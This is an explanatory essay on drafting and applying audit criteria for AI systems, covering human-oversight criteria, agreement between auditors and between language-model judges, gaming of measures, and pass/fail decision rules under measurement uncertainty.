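Poretschkin and colleagues point out that a program that analyses job applications needs different criteria from one that inspects car bodies for defects. Their method allows for this, and a fairness analysis of the car-body program could presumably be short. But two applications can pass against different criteria, which makes their results hard to compare. VCIO makes comparison easier because it grades every system on the same scale and treats context separately.

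### Human oversight in five criteria

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them, a word the EDPB advises drafters to avoid. The Act adds that the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias (the habit of trusting a machine too readily), override its output, and stop it. But it doesn't specify how an auditor would test whether someone understands the limits or is sufficiently aware of the bias.

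Suppose an employer uses a program that recommends which job applicants to reject, and recruiters make the final decision. The value is human control, the subject is the rejection process, and the head of recruitment is responsible. The developer has to build the override and stop functions, but oversight also depends on how the employer uses them. A drafter might write these five criteria, with numbers chosen for illustration:

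| Criterion | Evidence | Pass condition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recruiter decides on every recommended rejection before the applicant hears of it | Decision log and dates of rejection emails | No exceptions in 12 months | Whether the recruiter read the application |
| Each recruiter can overturn a recommendation without asking anyone | The auditor watches each recruiter overturn a test case | Every recruiter succeeds | Whether managers punish recruiters who do this often |
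| Each recruiter passes a yearly exam on the program's known errors and on automation bias | Exam papers | At least 80% for every recruiter | Whether recruiters remember any of it on a busy day |
| Recruiters catch wrong recommendations | 50 fictitious applications with wrong recommendations, which a compliance officer mixes into each quarter's work | Recruiters overturn at least 40 of the 50 | Errors unlike the planted ones |
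| The head of recruitment can switch the program off and continue by hand | A drill that the auditor watches | Within one hour | Whether anyone would notice that it was time to do so |

Under ForHumanity's own training requirement, people who oversee AI systems receive roughly two to three hours of teaching a year on topics that include automation bias, with a record for each person. Hours are easier to check than exam results, but they are weaker evidence of what anyone learned.

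The drafter can now try the criteria on some cases. A recruiter who confirms 400 rejections in an hour spends nine seconds on each and still satisfies the first criterion. A minimum reading time wouldn't help much, because the recruiter could leave each application open while doing something else. The planted errors work better, since a recruiter who doesn't read the applications is unlikely to find many of them. But a recruiter who shares one of the program's biases, such as a bias against older applicants, could catch most of the other errors and still confirm the biased rejections. The planted errors should therefore include some biased rejections.

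Without the planted errors, a company could pass with the right logs, permissions and exams even if its recruiters approved whatever the program recommended. The AI Ethics Impact Group warns that requirements about process alone may invite "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments. No criterion on the list, including the planted errors, covers whether the employer should use such a program at all.

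### SHALL, SHOULD and MAY

ForHumanity's criteria are not all mandatory. Each contains the word SHALL, SHOULD or MAY, and all three kinds require documentary evidence.

A SHALL is a requirement. ForHumanity uses it for legal duties and for protections it considers non-negotiable, provided that compliance is feasible. A SHOULD is a recommendation. A company can satisfy it by complying, or by documenting that it has accepted the risk of not complying and why it finds that risk tolerable. A MAY is a free choice, which the company satisfies by recording what it chose and the pros and cons.

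The rule for SHOULD makes a recommendation auditable. Under the criterion "A second recruiter SHOULD check every rejection", an employer fails if it has no second check and no document explaining why. An employer that writes "We have only one recruiter, and we accept that some mistakes will go unnoticed because we hire few people" passes, and the auditor doesn't have to judge how many mistakes are too many. However, the employer is accepting a risk that falls mainly on the applicants. If a set of criteria relied heavily on SHOULD, a company could accept many such risks in writing and still be certified.

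ForHumanity treats unresolved questions similarly, by requiring companies to document their answers and often to publish them. If drafters could not agree on which measure of fairness a hiring program should satisfy, they could require the employer to publish each group's selection and error rates and to explain its choice of measure. Under ForHumanity's manual, the documentation must include the arguments on each side, minutes of the debate, the conclusion, and the remaining risk. An auditor can easily check whether these documents exist. But the manual also requires companies to present the trade-offs to decision-makers "in an unbiased manner", and auditors may well disagree about what is unbiased.

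Another phrase in the manual, "Relevant Legal Frameworks", stands for whatever laws apply to the auditee. ForHumanity uses it so that one set of criteria can work in many countries and doesn't need rewriting whenever a law changes. The manual makes top management responsible for considering all applicable laws, and the certification body lists them in its audit plan. This should prevent some disputes later.

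Someone still has to work out which laws apply and what they require, and can easily get this wrong. As an example of how countries differ, the manual describes socioeconomic status as a protected characteristic in Scotland. The Equality Act 2010, which applies there, does not list it as one, although a separate duty requires some public bodies to consider socioeconomic disadvantage. An auditor who relied on the manual could test a private employer in Scotland against a rule that doesn't bind it.

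The phrase therefore leaves auditors, rather than the drafter, to resolve the ambiguity. In Kaplow's terms, part of the precise rule becomes a broad duty again. The EDPB asks the owners of EU-wide schemes to explain how they compiled their list of national laws and to keep dated versions of it. With such a list, auditors at least start from the same laws, even if they interpret them differently.

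### Making a criterion implementable

ForHumanity uses "implementable" to mean that a SHALL must be feasible. Engineers apply a similar rule to requirements for software and machines. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), international standard 29148, covers the characteristics of a good requirement. The software vendor Modern Requirements counts nine of them, including "feasible", which means achievable within the project's technical limits and budget.

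The engineers' "verifiable", "feasible" and "unambiguous" correspond to "measurable", "implementable" and "unambiguous" on the list for AI audits. The engineers have no counterpart for "binary" or "open", but they add that a requirement should be singular (covering only one thing), necessary and correct. INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, says a requirement should accurately represent the need behind it. This resembles Diver's congruence, which is not on the list for AI audits.

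Such lists are easier to write than to follow. Modern Requirements illustrates "unambiguous" by replacing "Increase website speed" with "Increase website loading speed by 1 second", which still doesn't specify the page, the connection, or the starting speed.

Feasibility also depends on a company's size. Fifty planted applications a quarter may be reasonable for an employer that receives 20,000 real ones, but not for one that receives 30. The EDPB wants criteria that scale to the needs of small firms. ForHumanity normally requires a company to have an ethics committee and a committee on algorithmic risk, but it lets one officer take over a committee's duties if that officer reports directly to top management. The board, the chief executive and the officer sign a letter listing the criteria the officer answers for, and the certification report must note that this arrangement increases the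 risk. This allows a small firm to pass while letting readers of the report see that it relies on one person.

A criterion is often easier to implement if it states a result and leaves the method open. An employer whose recruiters must catch 40 of 50 planted errors can achieve this through training, clearer screens or a lighter workload. The EDPB also lets companies choose measures that fit their circumstances. Yet its example of a good criterion for pseudonymisation specifies which encryption scheme to use. Naming the method makes sense when the result is hard to test. An auditor cannot tell from coded data whether someone will crack the code in five years, but can easily check which scheme the company used. However, a named scheme becomes outdated, and requiring it may exclude better ones. This is one reason payment-card security rules allow alternative ways to comply.

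### Which data protection schemes won approval

Only a few sets of criteria have been approved under Article 42. In 2026, eight years after the GDPR took effect, the register in the EDPB's *Certification Mechanisms and Data Protection Seals and Marks* had 14 entries for approved criteria. Several are new versions or extensions of older entries, so the 14 entries cover ten schemes. Three of the ten (Europrivacy, EuroPriSe and BC 5701) have an EU-wide seal, and the other seven are national.

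Some certification schemes have a limited scope. AUDITOR is for cloud services, and the EDPB records that Luxembourg's GDPR-CARPA excludes processing that specifically targets children under 16. If a scheme is presented as suitable for any kind of processing, the EDPB challenges its owner to show that auditors can apply it consistently. The EDPB also stresses that a certificate covers particular processing operations and does not mean that the company fully complies with the GDPR.

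Drafters may have to revise their criteria before winning approval. According to the EFDPO's *New EDPB opinion on certification criteria*, the EDPB found that EuroPriSe's criteria could lead to inconsistent application of the GDPR, and it required changes. EuroPriSe later won approval, at first as a national scheme.

The UK has its own version of the GDPR, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), approves criteria separately. In *How do we develop a certification scheme?*, the ICO asks for measurable outcomes and rejects criteria that merely restate the law. It also wants evidence that companies or consumers need the scheme. By April 2024 it had approved five sets of criteria, which cover the disposal of old IT equipment, age checks, the design of online services for children, legal services, and providers of training and qualifications. The approvals remain valid,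 but the ICO is reviewing them because of a data protection law that Parliament passed in 2025.

ForHumanity submitted a much broader scheme to the ICO, one that could apply to any system that processes personal data, including AI systems, in companies of any size. It was not among the five, and in July 2026 ForHumanity still listed it as "in progress" without explaining the delay. The scheme's breadth may have made approval harder, though general schemes can be approved in the EU. The EDPB has approved two (Europrivacy and BC 5701) for EU-wide seals, and national regulators have approved several others.

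## Unambiguous wording and whether auditors agree

A regulator can strike vague words like "suitable" from draft criteria, but can't tell from reading alone how auditors will interpret the rest. The drafters will find this hard to judge because they already know what they meant.

### Vagueness, ambiguity and open texture

Unclear wording can mean three different problems, which need different remedies.

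A word is vague if it has borderline cases. Health codes require "adequate spacing" between foods to prevent cross-contamination, as Ho (2017) notes in *Does Peer Review Work?*, a study of restaurant inspectors. Any inspector would pass a restaurant that keeps raw chicken a metre from salad and fail one where the two touch. At 5 centimetres, inspectors may disagree, even though they all understand the word "adequate".

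A phrase is ambiguous if it has two or more readings. Suppose a criterion requires an employer to test its hiring program for bias "every year", and the employer tests it in January 2025 and again in December 2026. One auditor passes the employer because it ran a test in each calendar year, and another fails it because 23 months passed between the tests. More evidence about the dates wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

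Open texture is the philosopher Friedrich Waismann's term for the possibility that a case will arise that nobody had in mind when they defined a word. For example, a criterion might require a recruiter to decide on every rejection that a hiring program recommends. A new version of the program might instead move weak applicants to the bottom of a list, which recruiters stop reading once they have filled the job. The drafters never considered whether this counts as recommending a rejection.

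Drafters can remove vagueness by setting an exact threshold, such as 10 centimetres, and ambiguity by specifying one meaning, such as "no more than 12 months apart". They cannot remove open texture in advance, because they would have to foresee every future product. The best they can do is rule on new cases quickly and publish the rulings, so that the next auditor doesn't have to guess.

### Measuring agreement

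An audit criterion is unambiguous if different people read it the same way. This can be tested by having several auditors apply it separately to the same evidence and comparing their results. The evidence must be the same because auditors who looked at different files could disagree even if the criterion were clear.

Suppose two auditors judge the same 100 systems.

| | Auditor B passes | Auditor B fails | Total |
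|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor A passes | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Auditor A fails | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 systems, so their raw agreement is 0.80. That sounds good, but each auditor passes 80% of the systems, and two people who did so at random would often agree by luck. Both would pass a system with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both would fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so chance agreement is 0.68. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

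kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

Kappa is 1 when the auditors always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. These two auditors have a kappa of a little over a third. Auditor B passes half of the systems that auditor A fails, so a company that failed A's audit might have passed B's.

Kappa also depends on how many systems pass. If the auditors had both passed 40 systems, both failed 40 and disagreed on the same 20, raw agreement would still be 0.80, but chance agreement would drop to 0.50 and kappa would rise to 0.60. Comparing kappas from audits with very different pass rates can therefore be misleading.

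### Thirty-one requirements or a thousand

*The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) compares nursing-home inspections in Australia and the United States. The Braithwaites began the comparison expecting precise rules to produce more agreement among inspectors than broad duties. From 1987, Australian inspectors rated homes against 31 broad requirements, including a "homelike environment" and respect for residents' dignity. American inspectors had more than 500 federal rules by 1986. Reformers cut these to 357, but Congress soon added more, and with state rules included, most inspectors were checking over a thousand. The Braithwaites were at first embarrassed to show the Australian list to American regulators.

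They then tested it in 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria. An independent nurse visited each home at the same time as a government team of two or three inspectors. The nurse and the team did not discuss what they saw, and rated every requirement as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". On the homelike environment, they gave the same rating in 88% of homes, and in 94% after comparing notes. The reliability coefficient for a home's total score was 0.93, where 1 is perfect.

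The American figures come from three earlier studies, which sent two teams to the same homes and counted how many violations both teams cited.

| Where | Homes | Time between the two visits | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 20 | About 30 days | 8% of all violations cited |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | 58% of all violations cited |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day | 25% of the rules that the first team cited |

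Any changes to the homes between visits explain little of the difference in findings. Most changes would have been repairs, yet in Wisconsin and Tennessee the second team found more violations than the first.

A bigger difficulty is that the two countries' figures measure different things. The American overlap excludes every rule that both teams rated as met, while the Australian percentages include such cases. Suppose two teams check 500 rules and each cites 12 violations, only 2 of which are the same. The teams agree on 480 of the 500 rules, or 96%, but the overlap is 2 out of 22, or 9%. Kappa is about 0.15, so the American inspectors would still do badly on a fairer measure. If half the Australian homes were homelike, 88% agreement would mean a kappa of at least 0.76. The difference between the countries is therefore probably real, but these studies don't show how large it is. The figure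 of 0.93 is also for total scores, in which disagreements on single requirements can cancel out, so it would be less reassuring to a company that had to pass every criterion.

The Braithwaites base their explanation largely on the 103 inspections they watched. Nobody can check a thousand rules in one visit. American inspectors formed an overall impression of a home, searched the rulebook for rules that fitted the problems they had noticed, and marked all the others as met without discussing them. They had forgotten some rules altogether. One team marked every dietary rule as met because the problems with the food were too serious to investigate in the time available. A dietician who came two weeks later failed the home on many of those rules. Inspectors could also cite one problem under one rule or several, depending partly on how hard they thought the home had been trying, so more rules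 gave them more discretion. Australian teams could discuss the evidence on each of their 31 requirements and had to explain their ratings to the home's managers.

Detailed instructions for checking the rules made matters worse. They took up time, and managers learned to produce the right paperwork, so an inspector who looked beyond the paperwork would disagree with one who didn't. Until 1990, American inspectors also had to examine a random sample of residents, and they often cheated to include someone visibly neglected.

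Australian inspectors settled many questions by asking the residents. For example, two inspectors can agree on whether residents like their food even if they may never agree on what good food is.

The Braithwaites themselves note that the samples were small and that all the studies had design flaws. They also note that a longer rulebook offers more ways to record the same problem under different rules, so part of the American disagreement is about classification. But they argue that this kind of disagreement still harms the homes it affects.

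A more serious worry is that inspectors can agree because neither looks closely. American inspectors watched nurses give out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more, but the initial Australian visits consistently missed such errors. The Australian result also covers only inspectors from the same state, and the Braithwaites suspect that inspectors from different states would agree less. AI auditors are likely to come from competing firms, so they may be more like inspectors from different states.

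The American rules were more numerous and more specific, so the comparison can't separate the effect of number from the effect of specificity. In a Wisconsin pilot study, professionals rated nine homes on just 11 criteria and reached an average reliability of 0.78, without the Australian system or its inspectors. On this evidence, the case for having few criteria is stronger than the case for leaving them vague.

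### Criteria written to be testable

Web accessibility is a harder test of whether good drafting produces agreement, because its drafters set a target for agreement. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.0 contain 61 criteria for making websites usable by people with disabilities. Under the guidelines, people can reliably test a criterion if at least 80% of knowledgeable evaluators would agree on the conclusion.

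Brajnik, Yesilada and Harper (2012), in *Is Accessibility Conformance an Elusive Property?*, tested whether evaluators reach 80% agreement. They had 25 experienced evaluators and 27 students with 14 hours of coursework independently audit four web pages against all 61 accessibility criteria. In a blog post with the same title, they report agreement of around 70% and conclude that experts will find 80% very difficult to reach.

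Even 80% is a lenient target. If 80% of evaluators would pass a page on a criterion and 20% would fail it, two evaluators picked at random reach the same result only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). With a 70/30 split, this falls to 58%. A website owner who disliked one evaluator's result would have a good chance of getting a different one from the next.

The researchers thought that a round-table discussion might increase agreement, but they knew of no study that had tried it. Ho later tested something similar in King County, Washington, by randomly assigning half the county's food inspectors to peer review. For 16 weeks, according to Stanford Law School, these inspectors spent one day a week visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague, and each scored the violations separately. They met weekly to discuss the differences.

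The inspectors disagreed in 60% of these joint visits. Ho and Elias (2019), in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*, add that inspectors cited major items of the code differently even when they agreed on the food risks. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how to apply the code. One inspector called comparing assessments a "wake-up call", according to the regulation blog Notice & Comment, which also points out that the federal model code runs to nearly 800 pages.

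Such differences can decide whether a restaurant passes. New York City once counted a score of 28 violation points as a failure, and Ho cites an audit there in which some inspectors gave 15 points on average and others gave 50. The city assigned inspectors to restaurants at random, so dirtier kitchens are unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

Across more than 28,000 solo inspections in King County, inspectors in the peer review programme recorded 17% to 19% more violations than the control group, and their results appeared to vary less from one inspector to another. But Ho and Elias report that substantial differences remained, so the county designed its public restaurant ratings to allow for them. It averages each restaurant's critical violations over four routine inspections and compares the restaurant with others in the same postal area, where the same inspector usually works. An AI audit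 that declares a company compliant after one visit by one auditor has no average or comparison to correct for that auditor's strictness or leniency.

Once restaurants had to display their ratings, inspectors cited fewer critical violations, but an independent team that observed the kitchens found no matching improvement. Inspectors had apparently become more reluctant to cite violations that would affect the displayed rating. Agreement between auditors in a test where no certificate is at stake may therefore be weak evidence of how they will behave in audits that decide certification.

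### When the auditors are language models

Agreement tests cost much less to run with language models as the judges, and some of these tests use rules for AI systems as the criteria. One such set of rules is OpenAI's Model Spec, a long document on how its models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values, such as doing as the user asks and giving sound business advice. They collected answers from OpenAI's models, then gave three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the full Model Spec, the request and the answer, and had each judge label the answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous.

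Claude flagged 48% of the 5,000 answers as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini flagged 37% and o3 flagged 36%. Pairs of judges agreed on 72% of answers on average, with a range of 68% to 77%. Since the judges flagged about 40% of answers on average, chance alone would produce 52% agreement. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance among more than two judges, was 0.42, which Zhang and colleagues call moderate.

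They checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the Model Spec rather than to oversights. In one case, a model wrote a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, as a parent had requested. The judge o3 passed the answer because it contained no false statements, while Claude failed it because omitting two well-established theories made the curriculum less accurate. The Model Spec requires factual accuracy, but its text leaves unclear whether an omission violates that requirement. In another case, a model used a made-up example to explain how banks assess loans. Claude passed the answer as educational material, while o3 failed it for giving financial advice without a disclaimer. None of the three judges was consistently the strictest.

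The method of combining the judges' votes greatly affected the results. Zhang and colleagues measured how often all five OpenAI models they tested broke the Model Spec on the same request. Among the requests that had divided those models most, this happened in 9.7% of cases if a majority of judges had to object to an answer, and in 49.4% if one objection was enough.

These requests were deliberately difficult, so judges would probably agree more often about everyday ones. Newer models may also be more consistent, but even a more capable judge cannot infer how the drafters wanted omissions treated if the drafters never decided that.

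### Splitting a judgement into yes-or-no questions

Breaking a broad question into small yes-or-no questions, as ForHumanity recommends, makes language models agree more. In *CheckEval*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 12 models evaluate summaries and chatbot replies. Evaluators usually rate a quality such as fluency from 1 to 5. CheckEval replaces this rating with questions like "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" and uses the share of "yes" answers as the score. The average agreement between models rose by 0.45, a large gain on a scale with a maximum of 1.

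The models agreed with each other much more than before, but their agreement with people improved less, and sometimes not at all. For GPT-4 Turbo, the average correlation with human ratings of summaries rose from 0.51 under an older rating method to 0.52. GPT-4o gained more, from 0.32 to 0.50, but on chatbot replies the correlation for Mistral-Small, a mid-sized model, fell from 0.58 to 0.47.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a procedure in which one model edits the unclear clauses of a scoring guide used by a panel of other models. The clearer guide increased the panel's consensus but not its agreement with humans. The Braithwaites illustrate the general problem with a 12-inch ruler that is really 13 inches long, so everyone who uses it gets the same wrong answer.

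Binary grading may improve agreement less than it appears to. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark with 2,593 criteria for AI systems that write research reports, compared binary grading with three-way grading, which allowed partial credit. Agreement between people and model judges was 0.72 to 0.76 with two grades and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. But two people guessing at random would agree half the time with two grades and a third of the time with three, a difference of about 17 percentage points. That is most of the roughly 20-point gain that *ResearchRubrics* attributes to removing partial credit.

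Checklists also help in only some tasks. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested six ways of writing checklists with eight models, using a checklist only where a model's repeated judgements had been inconsistent. Using checklists this way made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of method and model when the model picked the better of two answers, but in none when it scored a single answer.

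People can find it harder to judge separate criteria consistently than to judge an answer overall. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human raters scored students' written answers both ways. They agreed more on the overall score, and only 5 of 31 criteria in economics and 32 of 72 in medicine reached even tentatively acceptable agreement. Using separate criteria can also make it harder to notice what an answer leaves out. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a finding that judges who consider the whole answer with a detailed guide do better than judges who go item by item when completeness matters.

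### What raises agreement

An agreement test identifies the cases that need a ruling, which are those on which the auditors disagree. Zhang and colleagues suggest using such cases to decide where a specification needs more examples. King County did something similar when it wrote guidance on common violations that its inspectors had scored inconsistently. For "adequate spacing", two photographs of borderline shelves with a ruling on each would probably help more than a longer definition.

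Better wording can't remove every disagreement. In the Australian study, about half of the disagreements arose because the inspectors had collected different information. Specifying the evidence to collect addresses that half, but it should be a minimum that inspectors can go beyond. In a trial in New York State, the instructions told inspectors to judge the treatment of a bedsore from the patient's chart. One inspector also watched the treatment and found that the sore was getting worse. The evaluators recorded this as a departure from the instructions, and agreement would have been better if the inspector had missed the problem.

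The best evidence for training and discussion is the King County trial, because Ho assigned inspectors at random. It combined joint visits, weekly meetings and new guidance, so we can't tell which of them produced the effect. In Australia, discussion alone raised the reliability of total scores from 0.93 to 0.96. The nurse working alone more often admitted to having missed something than the team did. That may be because a team sees more, or because one person finds it hard to keep disagreeing with three. Auditors should therefore record their results before they talk. Otherwise the discussion, which is meant to reveal ambiguity, will hide it. Competing audit firms have little reason to meet, but whoever owns the criteria could send every accredited firm the same file once a year and publish how their results differ.

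Reducing the number of criteria matters most when a company has to satisfy all of them. Suppose a company complies with 30 criteria, and an auditor has a 2% chance of wrongly failing it on each one. If the errors are independent, the company passes with probability 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, and two auditors would reach the same overall result only half the time. With 5 criteria, the company would pass 90% of the time and the auditors would agree 83% of the time.

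Removing criteria can leave risks uncovered, but long lists often contain duplicates. In an American nursing home, tying a resident to a chair without good reason could break separate rules on restraint, doctors' orders, residents' choice, mobility and freedom of movement. A single criterion on restraint would cover the same act and give inspectors one place to record it.

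## Measuring compliance and deciding pass or fail

Auditors who interpret a criterion the same way still have to measure something and decide whether the result is good enough. What they measure may have little to do with the harm the drafters were worried about, and the measurement may be too imprecise to tell whether a company is just inside or just outside the limit.

### What auditors can measure

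For a program that recommends which job applicants to reject, an auditor could measure documents, processes, outputs and effects. Documents record what the employer has decided, such as its policy on bias. Processes are what its staff do, such as reading an application before confirming a rejection. Outputs are the program's recommendations, which the auditor can collect by running it on test applications. Effects are what happens to people, including who gets the jobs and how many good applicants are rejected.

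Items later in that list are usually harder to measure but more relevant. An auditor can find a policy in minutes. Watching recruiters takes days, and they may be more careful when watched. To test outputs, the auditor needs access to the program and a realistic set of applications. Effects can take years to appear, and some never do, because the employer doesn't find out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. Effects are still more relevant than policies, because a missing policy harms applicants only if it leads to effects such as wrong rejections.

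Running a program on 10,000 test applications may take less time than interviewing ten recruiters. It is easy to check that a document exists, but it can be hard to judge whether it is any good. Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems*, propose 56 criteria for auditing programs that make or support decisions about people. They expect that auditors can assess most of the documentation criteria only qualitatively, so the result will depend heavily on the auditor.

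Some criteria sound as if they measure effects but don't. Two of the 56 concern the monitoring of fairness and accuracy in real use, and a company satisfies them by having the infrastructure to monitor. It could meet both even if its dashboard showed the program rejecting every applicant over 50. A separate criterion on the model's fairness might catch this.

Whether a measure is valid depends on the conclusion that readers draw from it. A bias policy in an employer's files is good evidence that the employer has a policy but poor evidence that it treats applicants fairly. An audit report can prevent some misunderstanding by stating the narrower conclusion. Drafters can also test validity after enough audits. If employers that pass a criterion on training make as many wrong rejections as those that fail it, the criterion measures training but does not help identify employers that make fewer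 wrong rejections.

### When people manage the measure

The accounting scholar Michael Power described a further problem in *The Audit Society* (1997), a book about the spread of auditing in Britain. Auditors can rarely afford to observe an organisation's main work, such as teaching or surgery, so they examine the organisation's own system for checking quality, with its targets, forms and signatures. This gives the organisation a reason to produce more of what auditors examine. It hires people to keep the records, favours work that leaves a trace, and may end up defining good work as work it can document.

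Power saw two ways this could go wrong. Staff may keep the audit separate from their real work, so that a few people produce the evidence while everyone else carries on as before. Or the audit may distort the real work, as when a teacher spends the evening writing up the last lesson instead of preparing the next one.

Power's argument relies on institutional history and examples, so a drafter can't use it to estimate how much damage to expect. Audits are also meant to reshape organizations to some extent. If an employer starts logging its recruiters' decisions because an auditor will ask for the log, the employer becomes easier to audit, and a rejected applicant who complains has some evidence to point to. The change is harmful when improving the records makes the decisions worse.

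Goodhart's law describes a similar problem. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

A criterion might require recruiters to catch 40 of 50 planted errors. Before anyone sets this target, the recruiters who catch the most planted errors are probably those who read most carefully. Once their bonuses depend on meeting it, they have a reason to learn what a planted application looks like. If the compliance officer always invents postcodes that don't exist, a recruiter can catch all 50 by checking postcodes and skim the rest. The count is still accurate, but it no longer indicates how carefully the recruiter reads.

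The employer can make this harder by varying the planted applications and keeping them secret, even if the criterion is public. A second measure also helps, such as having an outsider re-read a random sample of real rejections. But drafters should expect companies to look for the easiest way to pass. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for reporting the context of AI evaluations, notes that companies in AI and other fields have strong incentives to game audits and to influence how the results are reported.

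### From a reading to a result

Even a valid measure that nobody has gamed contains some error. Laboratories have dealt with this for decades, and the main guide to deciding pass or fail from an uncertain measurement comes from the JCGM (2012), a joint committee of international measurement and standards organisations.

Suppose the restaurant inspector's thermometer has a standard uncertainty of 0.25 °C, which is the typical size of its error. The tolerance limit is the highest true temperature that the town permits, 5 °C. The acceptance limit is the highest reading that the inspector will pass. The distance between the two is the guard band. For an upper limit,

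acceptance limit = tolerance limit − guard band.

For a lower limit, such as a minimum score, the inspector adds the guard band instead.

If the thermometer's errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve and the inspector knows nothing else about the refrigerator, the probability that the refrigerator complies is

Φ((tolerance limit − reading) / standard uncertainty),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *z*. A reading of exactly 5 °C gives Φ(0), or 50%. Whichever result the inspector declares, there is an even chance that it is wrong.

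A decision rule sets how the inspector treats this uncertainty. Under simple acceptance, the guard band is zero, and the inspector compares the reading directly with the limit. Under guarded acceptance, the inspector passes only readings well inside the limit. Under guarded rejection, the inspector fails only readings well outside it. ILAC, the global association of laboratory accreditors, also describes a rule with four results in its guidance for laboratories and their customers, *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019). The table applies these rules to five readings, with a guard band of 0.5 °C (twice the standard uncertainty).

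| Reading | Chance that the refrigerator is too warm | Simple acceptance | Guarded acceptance | Guarded rejection | Four results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 °C | 0.8% | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 4.8 °C | 21% | Pass | Fail | Pass | Conditional pass |
| 5.0 °C | 50% | Pass | Fail | Pass | Conditional pass or conditional fail |
| 5.2 °C | 79% | Fail | Fail | Pass | Conditional fail |
| 5.6 °C | 99.2% | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

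(ILAC's two middle intervals both include the limit itself, so a reading of exactly 5.0 °C belongs to each of them. Writing an unambiguous criterion is hard even for specialists in measurement.)

The inspector can pass a refrigerator that is too warm, which is called false acceptance, or fail one that is cold enough, which is called false rejection. Guarded acceptance with this guard band keeps the chance of false acceptance at or below 2.3% for any refrigerator that passes. It also causes more false rejections, because for a given thermometer, lowering one risk raises the other.

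JCGM illustrates the tradeoff with a factory that makes precision resistors, of which about 90 in 100 meet the specification. The factory measures each one and applies a small guard band. Of every 100 resistors, it accepts 84, including one faulty one, and throws away 16, including 7 good ones. This reduces the customer's fault rate from 10% to about 1%.

For speeding tickets, the guard band goes on the other side of the limit because it protects drivers from a false accusation, not customers from a bad resistor. In JCGM's example, the speed limit is 100 km/h and the radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%. Police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue tickets only for readings of about 107 km/h or more. JCGM treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision because it depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

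AI audit criteria raise the same choice between guarded acceptance and guarded rejection. If a criterion for a medical program uses guarded acceptance, the company has to show that the program is safe, and doubtful cases fail. Under guarded rejection, the auditor has to show that the program is unsafe, and doubtful cases pass. A criterion that sets a numerical limit but no decision rule leaves this choice to the auditor.

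Auditors should not choose the decision rule after seeing the measurement, since they could then produce either result. ILAC expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before the work starts, and the laboratory has to name it in its report. ILAC also says the party receiving the statement of conformity specifies the rule and takes the risk. That is reasonable when a factory sends its own gauges for calibration. In an audit, though, the customer is usually the auditee, and the people at risk are diners, patients or job applicants who had no part in choosing the rule. So whoever writes the criterion should also write the decision rule.

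If the guard band grows with the auditor's uncertainty, guarded rejection rewards a company for hiring an auditor with poor instruments, because the auditor will then struggle to prove a violation. To avoid this, some regulators cap the uncertainty, for example at a third of the permitted error. The World Anti-Doping Agency instead sets the same guard band for every laboratory, regardless of how precise each laboratory's equipment is.

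### The four-fifths rule in small samples

Measurements based on counts of people are also uncertain. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign that a hiring procedure may put the group at a disadvantage. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. According to the National Law Review (2026), the Guidelines define a selection procedure broadly enough to include AI screening tools.

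Suppose a program selects 30% of applicants from each of two groups in the long run, so the true ratio is 1. In one year, 50 people from each group apply. By luck, the program might select 17 from one group and 12 from the other, which gives a ratio of 0.71. To find how often luck alone produces a ratio below 0.8, it is easiest to work with the logarithm of the ratio, which is roughly normal with a standard error of

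√[(1 − *p*₁) / (*n*₁*p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂) / (*n*₂*p*₂)],

where *p* is a group's true selection rate and *n* its number of applicants. Here that is √(0.7/15 + 0.7/15), or 0.306. The logarithm of 0.8 is −0.223, which is only 0.73 standard errors below zero. Either group can come out lower, so both tails of the curve count, and together they contain about 47% of the probability. Nearly half the time, a program that treats the groups identically would fail.

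The second column below repeats this calculation for larger samples. The third column shows the opposite mistake, which is passing a program that should fail. That program selects 30% of one group and 21% of the other, so its true ratio is 0.70.

| Applicants per group | Program with a true ratio of 1.00 fails | Program with a true ratio of 0.70 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47% | 30% |
| 100 | 30% | 28% |
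| 200 | 14% | 22% |
| 500 | 2% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 4% |

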